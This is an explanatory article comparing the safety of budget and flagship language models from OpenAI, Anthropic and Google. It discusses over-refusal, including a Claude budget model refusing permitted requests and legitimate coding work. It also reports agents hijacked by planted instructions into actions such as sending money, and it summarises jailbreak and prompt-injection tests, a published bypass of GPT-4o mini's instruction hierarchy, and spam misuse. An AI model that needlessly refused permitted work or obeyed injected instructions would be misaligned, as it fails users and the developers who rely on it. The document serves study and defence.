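# Safety of budget AI models compared with flagship models from the same provider

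## What model tiers are and how their safety is compared

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sell each generation in tiers. The flagship is the provider's most capable generally available model in that generation. The budget tier is a cheaper, faster model, which the company may have trained partly on a larger model's outputs, a method known as distillation. Models of different tiers from the same provider and roughly the same generation are called siblings. Buyers can easily compare siblings' prices, but it is much harder to find out whether the cheaper model refuses dangerous requests as reliably, resists attacks as well, and gets as much testing and protection. The answer also depends on what counts as safety and how it is measured.

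### Names and prices

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than an English word. They set one price for the text a customer sends in and a higher one for the text the model writes. These were the list prices in early December 2026, in US dollars per million tokens (input / output):

| Provider | Flagship | Budget tier | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 to 1 |
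| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 to 1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, $4 / $20 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, $1.50 / $7.50 | under 3 to 1 |

The prices of the two $8 flagships come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), a post on a developer's weblog that follows model prices closely. Luna's price is from OpenAI's price list, and Haiku's is from Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Google's flagship prices doubled when their launch discount ended at the end of November, while Hydrogen's price did not change (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). Models priced between the flagships and the budget models include GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 / $10, GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 / $5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 / $20.

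So the discount on a "budget" model varies widely. Hydrogen is modestly cheaper than its siblings, while Luna and Haiku cost a tiny fraction of the flagship price. Luna's and Haiku's low prices are also recent. Haiku 4.5, the previous version, cost $1 / $5, ten times the present rate (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). The new rate applies only up to 100,000 tokens of input, after which it rises fivefold. Luna started at $1 / $6 in June 2026, and Willison (2026) recorded a cut to $0.20 / $1.20 at the end of July. Two months later, the GPT-6 version halved the input price. Google's budget price has risen instead. Hydrogen, which TrustList describes as the successor to Google's Flash line (*Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026), costs twice what Gemini 3.8 Flash costs until the end of the year.

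A model name can also change tiers between generations. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol is the flagship, at $5 / $30, with Terra and Luna below it. Three months later, OpenAI had put a new model, Astra, at the top, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) described GPT-6 Sol as a mid-priced workhorse. OpenAI's own pages also label the models differently. A help page lists Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" and Sol as "GPT-6", while the developer price list groups Astra, Sol and Luna under "Flagship models". A safety score for "Sol" therefore means little without the generation number, because Sol was the top model in GPT-5.6 but is a cheaper one in GPT-6.

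### Who ends up with the cheap model

Some developers choose the lowest tier on purpose because they have a lot of text to process and want a fast, cheap model for sorting messages, pulling figures out of documents or answering customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim their lowest tiers at that kind of work.

Software also chooses which model to use. An AI agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and it can pass parts of the task to other models. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, from Anthropic, gives the example of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 drawing up a plan and directing several Haiku 4.5s to carry out the parts in parallel. Google plans a similar division of labour for Hydrogen, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, calls a "daily driver for agentic workflows". Carbon or Argon makes the design decisions, and Hydrogen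 writes the code and runs the tests. A customer who picked the flagship may therefore have a budget model opening the web pages and reading the files, which is the position that matters most for some attacks.

Some users don't choose which tier they use. When GPT-5 came out, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries of ChatGPT users who had hit their usage limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The same person could therefore encounter two sets of safety behaviour. Willison (2026) notes in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* that Hydrogen is both the model Google gives to non-paying users and the one behind the AI features in Google Search. Much of the public uses Google's models only through Hydrogen.

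### Three things people call safety

In the simplest sense, a model is safe if it declines to help when someone directly asks for something harmful. Evaluators send it requests that break the provider's policy and measure the harmless response rate, the share of requests for which it gives no harmful help. OpenAI's version, not_unsafe, is the share of outputs that do not break its content policy, as judged by another language model. OpenAI chose this wording because it trained the GPT-5 models to give "safe completions", which answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. Such an answer counts as not unsafe even though the model did not refuse.

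A model that refused every request would get full marks for refusing harmful ones, so neither model's score means much without its over-refusal rate, which is how often it turns down requests that the policy permits. If a budget model scores one point higher than the flagship on harmful requests but five points worse on permitted ones, it has probably learned to distinguish the two less precisely, and the one-point gain is weak evidence that it is safer.

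A model can be excellent at refusing blunt requests but poor at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection, because these attacks make the request look like something else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for instance by disguising the purpose of the request. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or code file, and the model may obey them when it reads them. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for prompt injection in browsing, the outputs of connected tools, and coding.

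Safety also covers the protections a provider puts around a model and the information it publishes. The protections include reviews of suspicious accounts, limits on who gets access, and safety filters, which are separate classifiers that check prompts or outputs and can block them in real time. The main document is the system card or model card, which describes a model's properties and reports its safety tests. Sibling models can differ in their protections and documentation even when they behave alike. The GPT-5 card mainly covers the two large models and puts the tests of the others in an appendix. Anthropic reported a lower rate of misaligned behaviour for Haiku 4.5 than for its larger siblings. In the same announcement, it released Haiku 4.5 under a less restrictive protection standard because it judged that the model could contribute little to weapons of mass destruction.

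Filters complicate any comparison of attack resistance because a test may measure either the model or the whole product. Model-level robustness is the resistance that remains when the outside filters are switched off. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is trained to refuse prohibited requests, and that classifiers check its output for cyber and biological misuse as it writes. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer, have a larger reasoning model read the conversation, and withhold the text. The company adds that the exact configuration varies from model to model.

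The distinction between models and products matters because a filter can change the safety gap without any change to the models. Suppose an attack succeeds against a flagship 2% of the time and against the same provider's budget model 6% of the time, and that a filter blocks 90% of the resulting bad outputs from either one. With the filter on both, bad outputs would reach users in 0.2% and 0.6% of attacks. If only the flagship had the filter, the rates would be 0.2% and 6%, and the gap would grow from threefold to thirtyfold. Testing only the models would miss this change, and testing only the products would not show whether training or filtering caused the gap.

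### Counting repeated attempts

Attackers do not stop after one failure, so evaluators often report the attack success rate within *k* attempts: the share of test scenarios in which at least one of *k* attacks works. It can be far higher than the rate for a single try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

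1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 2% and 15 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. After 100 attempts it is 87%. Small differences between sibling models also grow with repeated attempts. A model that yields 4% of the time looks nearly as good as one that yields 2% of the time, but over 15 attempts their chances of yielding at least once are 46% and 26%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Scenarios differ in difficulty. If one scenario in ten fails on 20% of attempts and the other nine never fail, the average for a single attempt is still 2%, but only about 10% of scenarios fail within 15 attempts. If a few scenarios always fail and the rest never do, extra attempts add nothing. Account reviews also make repeated attempts less effective, because someone who repeatedly trips a filter may lose the account before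 the fifteenth try.

Skilled attackers have the opposite effect, because they adjust what failed and so give a later attempt a better chance than the first. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 announcement that a protection that works only against a fixed set of known attacks is not robust enough. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, further successes take almost no extra effort, so the attempts are far from independent. Nobody can therefore confidently calculate a 15-attempt figure from a single-attempt one. Someone has to run the 15 attempts, and two sibling models are comparable only if they faced the same attacker with the same number of tries.

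### What spoils a comparison

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the test is small. Suppose a flagship handles 97% of 200 harmful prompts safely and its budget sibling handles 95%. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.2 points for the flagship and 1.5 for the sibling. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, as large as the gap itself, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. To detect a true 2-point gap four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. Even if a model has no failures in 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

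Splitting a test into categories makes this worse. Across twenty categories, one "significant" difference will turn up on average even if the models are identical. The GPT-5 card is fairly careful about this when comparing gpt-5-main, the fast model without extended reasoning, with its predecessor GPT-4o. It attributes several of the lower scores to noise and identifies two as statistically significant, those for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs for the latter and judged the violations to be of low severity, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

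That comparison is also typical in that it sets a new model against an older one. This shows whether a provider is improving, but readers have to work out how its current tiers differ from separate tables. Even models in the same current line-up can differ in age, which complicates comparing them. OpenAI now updates each tier on its own schedule, so in December 2026 the newest Luna dates from September and the newest Astra from November. If Astra does better, some of the difference may be due to two more months of safety work rather than to its size.

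Reasoning settings may matter more than either. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and customers can adjust how much they do. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 on not_unsafe and gpt-5-main scored 0.934, which are failure rates of 0.5% and 6.6%. These are separate models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap this size between two large models of the same generation is a reason not to compare a budget model that answers immediately with a flagship that reasons first. Reasoning settings can also vary within a single model. According to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Willison, Haiku 5.5 costs about 4 cents per task at low effort and 25 cents at a much higher setting, and its capability score rises from about 19 to about 34. Evaluators should therefore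 report the effort setting with any safety result for Haiku 5.5.

Old benchmarks can hide real differences in safety. OpenAI writes that its recent models do almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer gives a useful signal. It built a harder set with long conversations that resemble real use. When two models from the same provider both score 99% on a test, they may be equally safe, or the test may be too easy to separate them.

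Low capability is the hardest confounder to remove. A model can fail to cause harm because it refused, or because it complied but lacked the ability to do what was asked. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, the mini version 22% and the smaller nano version 11%. Trivia is a poor proxy for dangerous expertise, but the smaller models probably have less of that too, so if one jailbreak got all three to answer the same technical question, nano's answer would be the most likely to be wrong. A grader looking for usable help might then mark it harmless. Similarly, an agent that follows a planted instruction but fails to complete the task can be mistaken for one that resisted.

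Providers can fairly give a weak model lighter safeguards while it remains weak, but its weakness is not evidence of good safety training. Budget models may not stay weak for long. Haiku 4.5 coded about as well as Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had considered state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost. Evaluators can distinguish weakness from good safety training by recording whether the model tried to comply with a harmful request as well as whether it succeeded.

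## GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o: a protection that reached the cheap model first

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its cheapest model a defence that its flagship did not yet have. GPT-4o, the flagship, had come out in May. GPT-4o mini followed on 18 July at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which Willison (2024) calculated was 33 times cheaper than GPT-4o for input and 25 times cheaper for output. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), that the mini was the first model to use a training method called the instruction hierarchy, at least in the API, the service developers use to build on its models. Both models are now old, and in GPT-5.6 the cheapest tier instead has one safeguard fewer than the other tiers.

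The rest of the mini's safety work relied on GPT-4o's. OpenAI wrote that the two models had the same built-in mitigations, that more than 70 outside experts had tested GPT-4o, and that it had applied lessons from those tests to both models. It mentioned no outside experts testing the mini. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI also published no benchmarks of the mini's improved safety, so the evidence that the new method worked on this model comes from outside the company.

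### How the training works

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trace jailbreaks and prompt injection to the same weakness, which is that a model often gives a stranger's text as much authority as its developer's. They therefore ranked the sources of text by authority. The system message, in which a developer sets out what an application should do, comes first, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools, such as search results and web pages. OpenAI has since split the top rank, placing its own system messages above those of developers.

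The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer has set up a car sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction and carry on, or refuse if it can't sensibly do so.

The researchers built separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. The researchers placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For the conflicting ones, they used a method they call context ignorance, training the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

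For tasks such as translation or summarising, where nothing in the user's text should count as an instruction, the team used one model to write the injections and another to produce the target answers. The second model's system message included an extra warning to treat any instructions in the text as data. GPT-4 checked the answers, and the team discarded every example in which the injection had still worked. They then trained the final model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it learned to act as if it had been warned. For web browsing, they trained an attacking model, rewarding it whenever it confused the target model, and planted its output in search results. The correct answer was still the one the model would have given without the injection.

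The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce target answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The model is meant to finish the legitimate task and to refuse only when no such task is left or when the user asks for something the system message protects, such as a password.

Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a copy that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It also rose by up to 34% on attacks the team had deliberately left out of training, including all jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. General capability scores stayed about the same, but the trained model refused too often on two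 tests, one of innocent questions about its system message and one of permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Both tests target cases where the training is most likely to cause unnecessary refusals, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer of them. The team also expected powerful attacks to still work.

GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous cheap model, in ChatGPT. OpenAI lists Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, among the people who led the mini's development. The method thus passed from one budget model to the next, which may explain the order of release better than a decision to protect the cheap tier first.

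### The two models under the same attack

The best available comparison uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for prompt injection. It simulates email, messaging, banking and travel applications and contains 97 user tasks. These are paired with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account, to make 629 security cases. In each case, the agent encounters a planted instruction while working on the user's task. Program code, rather than a language model, then checks the state of the application to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the agent finished the user's task.

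*The Task Shield* (2024), a paper on a defence for such agents, reports results for both GPT-4o and the mini. The attack was a planted message presenting the attacker's errand as important, and each case ran once. These are the results without any added defence:

| Application | Security cases | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, mini | User tasks solved without attack, GPT-4o | User tasks solved without attack, mini |
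|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 240 | 40.4% | 17.9% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Slack (messaging) | 105 | 92.4% | 57.1% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 62.5% | 34.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 140 | 11.4% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| All | 629 | 47.7% | 27.2% | 69.1% | 68.0% |

The attack worked in 300 of the 629 cases against GPT-4o and 171 against GPT-4o mini. That gap is far too large to be chance, even though the cases reuse the same 27 attacker goals and so are not fully independent. GPT-4o mini did worse only in travel, by three cases out of 140, a difference that means little.

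Some of the mini's advantage could still come from low capability, which can look like resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an attack success rate of 8.4%, but it solved only a third of the ordinary tasks. The mini solved about as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o overall, so low capability is a poor explanation for its overall advantage. It is a better explanation for the results in Slack and in banking, where the mini solved 8 of the 16 user tasks and GPT-4o solved 12. Workspace provides the clearest evidence of real resistance, because the mini was the more capable agent there and still fell for less than half as many attacks.

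GPT-4o mini was hijacked less often than GPT-4o, but under attack both models completed about half of the user tasks. GPT-4o mini did much better in the workspace application (59% against 24%) and worse in the other three.

The instruction hierarchy's share of the gap is harder to determine. *The Task Shield* attributes GPT-4o mini's lower rate to safety training, which is the most likely cause, but the two models differ in other ways too, and nobody outside OpenAI could test a mini without the hierarchy. Size and capability alone do not determine these results either. In the original AgentDojo tests, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved more tasks than the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet, and injections succeeded less often against Opus (11% versus 27%).

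The wording of the attack matters about as much as the choice of model. When Debenedetti and colleagues changed the planted message to address GPT-4o by another model's name, the success rate dropped from 45.8% to 23.7%. That drop is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the mini. Two older styles of injection worked on GPT-4o less than 6% of the time, so a better-trained model had little room to improve. The mini also looks almost immune to simple attacks. *SecAlign* (2024), which proposes a rival training method, measured a 1% success rate for a basic injection against it. Its researchers could not try attacks that use a model's internals to search for effective wording, because OpenAI offers the mini only through its API.

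The table therefore compares the two models against one fixed attack, with one try per case. NIST, the US standards agency, ran its own AgentDojo tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then recommended evaluations that adapt to the system under test and count repeated attempts. AgentDojo also doesn't test whether GPT-4o mini refused harmful requests from users as often as GPT-4o did, because the user in these cases is always innocent.

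Task Shield, an external defence that checks each instruction and tool call against the user's goals, nearly eliminated the difference between the two models. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.1% for GPT-4o and 2.2% for GPT-4o mini. A much cruder defence, repeating the user's request after each tool call, left the rates at 27.8% for GPT-4o and 9.4% for GPT-4o mini. A developer who used only the cruder defence would still have been considerably safer with GPT-4o mini, at least against this attack.

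### A trained habit and a security boundary

Testers bypassed GPT-4o mini's protection within days of its release. One of them, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, concluded in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, on the blog Embrace The Red, that "system instructions are still not a security boundary". Willison shared the finding four days after the launch and added that the instruction hierarchy had little effect on common injection methods.

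A security boundary holds no matter what an attacker sends. Wallace and colleagues borrowed their idea from operating systems, which stop an ordinary program from reaching protected memory however it is written. But a language model still processes messages of every rank as text, and training only makes it more likely to follow the higher-ranked ones. An attack success rate of 27% instead of 48% is a real improvement, but it doesn't justify trusting the model with a password.

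Rehberger did notice some progress. For example, injected instructions tended to lose their effect later in a conversation. He also noted that developers often paste untrusted text into a system or user message, which gives the text a rank it should not have. The ranking does not solve this problem. He advised assuming that the system message can fail, and never relying on it alone to protect data or to control tools that can do damage. This applies to GPT-4o as much as to the mini, but it matters more in a cheap model that developers may choose because of a promised protection.

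### The same idea on GPT-5 Mini

OpenAI returned to the method in March 2026, again on a budget model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the *i*-th source of instructions, counting down from the most trusted. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

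Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a format for structured data. If the user asks for the word "kiwi" to be included, the model can follow both instructions by writing JSON that contains the word. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no answer can satisfy both, so the model should ignore that request and answer in JSON.

The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions, because failure on a hard task might only show that the model could not do it. Each task has a high-ranking instruction and a short Python program that checks whether the response obeys it. During training, an attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5 Mini then answers the final version several times, and the Python program assigns the reward. Wallace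 and colleagues had relied on target answers and on GPT-4 as a judge. A fixed program is harder to exploit than a judge model, but it limits the tasks to those a program can check.

To discourage over-refusal, one group of tasks makes permitted requests look forbidden and counts a refusal as a failure. Without these tasks, the model scored slightly higher on robustness, but its average helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

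The trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, was better at almost everything the training targeted. Its score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00, although the attacks in that set do not adapt. When the system message included a written safety policy, training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

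The test with human attackers is more demanding. OpenAI hired 127 people, let them refine their attacks, and usually offered a $510 bounty for each pairing of a model with a type of task. Only 1.5% of single attempts on the original model, GPT-5 Mini, worked, but by trying repeatedly the attackers broke 36.2% of the tasks. They broke 11.7% on the trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task (52 on average, against 33).

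The drawback appeared in ordinary conversation. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on questions resembling real ChatGPT use, and a score for users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Science and mathematics scores held steady. OpenAI's own summary, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists all of these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which is generous given the two declines. However, it gives no number of questions or margin of error for the win rate, so the five-point fall could be chance.

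If the fall is real, whether it is worth accepting depends on what the cheap model is for. A company that uses it to pull figures out of invoices will hardly notice a slightly less appealing chat style and has good reason to want a model that ignores instructions hidden in an invoice. Resistance to injection is less useful in a free chatbot with no access to email or files, where the lower quality affects every user. Buyers can judge answers in an afternoon, but they usually learn about weak resistance only after an attack. A provider competing on quality at a low price therefore has some incentive to leave the more robust version unreleased. OpenAI describes GPT-5 Mini-R as an internal model, so the GPT-5 Mini that customers used may not have had these gains.

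There is also an economic argument for accepting this trade-off. The provider pays for training once, while a second model that checks every answer adds to the cost of each one, which matters more for a cheap product. Guo and colleagues found that several added defences helped the original GPT-5 Mini but did little for the trained version, and sometimes made it worse. A monitor still cut the human attackers' success from 11.7% to 7.1%. The experiment did not include a flagship, so it cannot show whether a larger model would have gained the same robustness with less loss of quality.

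Researchers outside this project have kept working on the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the preferred answer and the rejected one, so no language model is needed to write or grade the answers.

### Cheap text and the AkiraBot spam campaign

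Unlike the attackers discussed above, who try to turn a model against its developer or user, the attacker in the AkiraBot campaign was the developer. In April 2025, SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described AkiraBot as a program that posted advertisements for dubious search-ranking services through websites' contact forms and chat boxes. It reportedly used GPT-4o mini to write a different message for each site based on the site's content, which makes spam harder to catch with filters that look for repeated text. SentinelLabs estimated that AkiraBot had targeted more than 400,000 websites since September 2024 and successfully spammed at least 80,000. OpenAI disabled the account key involved.

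Price matters to this kind of business because spam earns very little per message. If each message took 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, 400,000 messages would have cost about $110 with GPT-4o mini and $3,200 with GPT-4o at July 2024 list prices. A difference that large could decide whether tailoring each message is worthwhile.

The case is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o mini was easier to misuse than GPT-4o. The spammers' system message cast the model as an assistant that writes marketing messages, and a single request of that kind looks like ordinary office work. GPT-4o would probably have written the same text. The instruction hierarchy could not help, because under it the model trusts the system message, which the spammers had written. The abuse was visible only in the volume of requests and in where the messages went, so OpenAI had to monitor accounts to stop it, whichever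 model the spammers used.

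## Claude Haiku 4.5: refusals close to the larger models, with fewer tests behind them

OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in 2024 without publishing benchmarks of its improved safety. Fifteen months later, in October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 with 39 pages of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports most of these results alongside those of two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 is the natural flagship for this comparison because it was two weeks old, Anthropic called it its frontier model, and it beat the larger Opus 4.1 on many tests of ability.

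### Harmful requests and permitted ones

Anthropic's evaluators sent each model single messages. Some plainly broke the company's usage policy, and others were permitted but touched on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% (± 0.21) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% (± 0.22) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
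| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.72% (± 0.20) | 4.26% (± 0.75) |

These results show no clear difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 gave harmful help twice as often as Haiku 4.5 (1.24% against 0.62%). That difference is probably real, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports that Sonnet's slightly smaller lead over Opus was statistically significant. The models' age may explain the difference better than their size, since Anthropic rebuilt its safety training for Sonnet 4.5, after releasing Opus 4.1.

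Haiku 3.5, the previous budget model, has the best score in the table on harmful requests, partly because it refused too much. It would not tell parents about common warning signs of radicalisation, or describe the health problems that survivors of labour trafficking often have. Over 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, Haiku 3.5 would give 34 fewer harmful answers than Haiku 4.5 and 424 more needless refusals. Anthropic found that the difference in harmful answers could be due to chance, but the difference in needless refusals was far too large for that.

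Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5 differed on harmful requests mostly in scientific areas, such as biological or radiological weapons. Haiku 4.5 sometimes responded as if the user had an academic purpose and gave a general answer with many caveats, while Haiku 3.5 refused. Anthropic judged these answers far too vague to help an attacker, but said it was working on more consistent refusals in these areas.

Haiku 3.5, which refused bluntly, had the best score on single messages but was the easiest model to persuade in longer conversations. Anthropic generated exchanges of up to 15 turns and graded each with a rubric written for that test case. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in certain risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the time or less in every area, roughly the same as Sonnet 4.5. In the weapons conversations, a user might claim to be a molecular biologist and then ask questions that fitted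 the claim less and less. Haiku 3.5 more often continued to accept the claim, while Haiku 4.5 detected the change.

The single-message scores are also of little use for comparing Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, because nearly every recent Claude model scores almost perfectly. Anthropic wrote in September that these tests were becoming saturated, and it ran them only in English. The models differed more on tests of bias. One standard set of questions checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. When the text contained the information needed to answer, Haiku 4.5 was right 71.2% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 82.2% and Opus 4.1 90.7%. Haiku's lower score probably reflects weaker reading comprehension as much as prejudice.

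In another test, Anthropic asked each model to argue for and against the same political position and compared the two answers. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each gave substantially uneven answers 5.3% of the time in their default mode. When Anthropic included runs in extended thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, the overall rates were 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. Extended thinking therefore made Sonnet more even-handed and Haiku less so. The samples were small, but the results are a reason to check whether a setting that improves the flagship also improves the smaller model.

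### Malicious requests in Claude Code

To test misuse of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic wrote 49 prompts that a model should refuse, such as requests for malware or covert monitoring software. Another 61 prompts covered work it should help with, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. The evaluators ran both sets with and without extra instructions in the system message and a reminder attached to files that the model opens. The first version of these additions made Haiku 4.5 refuse too much legitimate work, so Anthropic revised the system message before release.

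| Condition | Malicious prompts refused, Haiku 4.5 | Malicious prompts refused, Sonnet 4.5 | Permitted prompts allowed, Haiku 4.5 | Permitted prompts allowed, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 69.39% | 66.94% | 88.85% | 97.54% |
| Earlier instructions | 96.33% | 96.73% | 81.48% | 92.79% |
| Revised instructions | 99.17% | 95.51% | 87.71% | 100% |

On their own, both models refused only about two thirds of the malicious prompts. Adding text to their instructions raised that by about 30 percentage points, far more than the difference between the models. How well this works depends on the model, though, and Haiku 3.5 refused just 79.92% with the same revised instructions.

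Haiku's lead over Sonnet on malicious prompts is too small to mean much. A score of 69.39% is 34 prompts out of 49, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 80%. Each prompt is worth about two percentage points, so Haiku led by about one prompt without the instructions and by less than two with the revised ones. Sonnet's 66.94% isn't a whole number of prompts out of 49, but it matches 164 out of 245, so Anthropic probably ran each prompt five times. Repeating the prompts reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty about how it would handle 49 different prompts.

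*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against using the usual method of calculating error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Anthropic gives error bars for the single-message tests but not for the Claude Code ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that omitting them is common in the field.

The evidence is stronger that Haiku 4.5 refuses more legitimate requests than Sonnet. It allowed fewer of them in all three conditions, and with the revised instructions it refused about one in eight while Sonnet refused none. Chance would rarely produce that gap of seven or eight prompts out of 61. Haiku also refused slightly more of the malicious requests, though perhaps by luck. This pattern looks more like less precise judgement of what is harmful than better protection. A company that hires people to test its own defences would notice the extra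 refusals.

Haiku 4.5 scored 100% on a separate set of 150 malicious coding requests, and Sonnet 4.5 failed on two of them. Haiku refused only 69% of the 49 Claude Code prompts, so a single figure for "refuses malicious code" would depend mostly on which prompts the evaluator chose.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Anthropic also ran three internal tests of prompt injection. In the computer use test, the model operates a virtual machine by clicking and typing, and may come across a compromised file or website. The second test uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other services, with simulated email, messaging and shared documents. In the tool use test, the model runs commands and reads files, scripts and command outputs. These are the shares of attacks prevented:

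| Test | Cases | Haiku 4.5, no filter | Sonnet 4.5, no filter | Haiku 4.5, with filter | Sonnet 4.5, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 70 to 110 | 72.2% | 78.0% | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| MCP | 70 to 110 | 92.5% | 92.0% | not reported | 94.0% |
| Tool use | 500 | 93.4% | 96.0% | not reported | 99.4% |

The tool use test is the most informative about the models themselves because it is the largest. About 33 attacks worked on Haiku and 20 on Sonnet, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap in computer use looks bigger, but with around 100 cases it is only about one standard error. The MCP scores differ by less than one case. Together, the tests suggest but do not establish that Haiku was slightly easier to hijack than Sonnet.

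Adding a safety filter put Haiku ahead of Sonnet at resisting attacks in computer use. The filter stopped 73% of the attacks that had worked on Haiku but only 21% of those that had worked on Sonnet. Anthropic credits the filter built for computer use but does not explain why it helped Haiku so much more. Anthropic may have improved the filter between the two rounds of testing, in which case Sonnet's customers would have benefited from the better version too. The 92.4% result is good news for Haiku users, but it is poor evidence that Haiku itself is more resistant than Sonnet.

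Anthropic reported no filtered results for Haiku in the other two tests, because external testing had shown minimal benefit from the filters there. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Sonnet, where the filter reduced successful attacks in tool use from 4% to 0.6%. If Haiku runs without a filter in those settings, attacks on the finished product would succeed 6.6% of the time, eleven times as often as on Sonnet, even though the two models' rates without filters differ by less than a factor of two. The difference matters when Sonnet delegates work to several Haiku instances, which then read many of the files.

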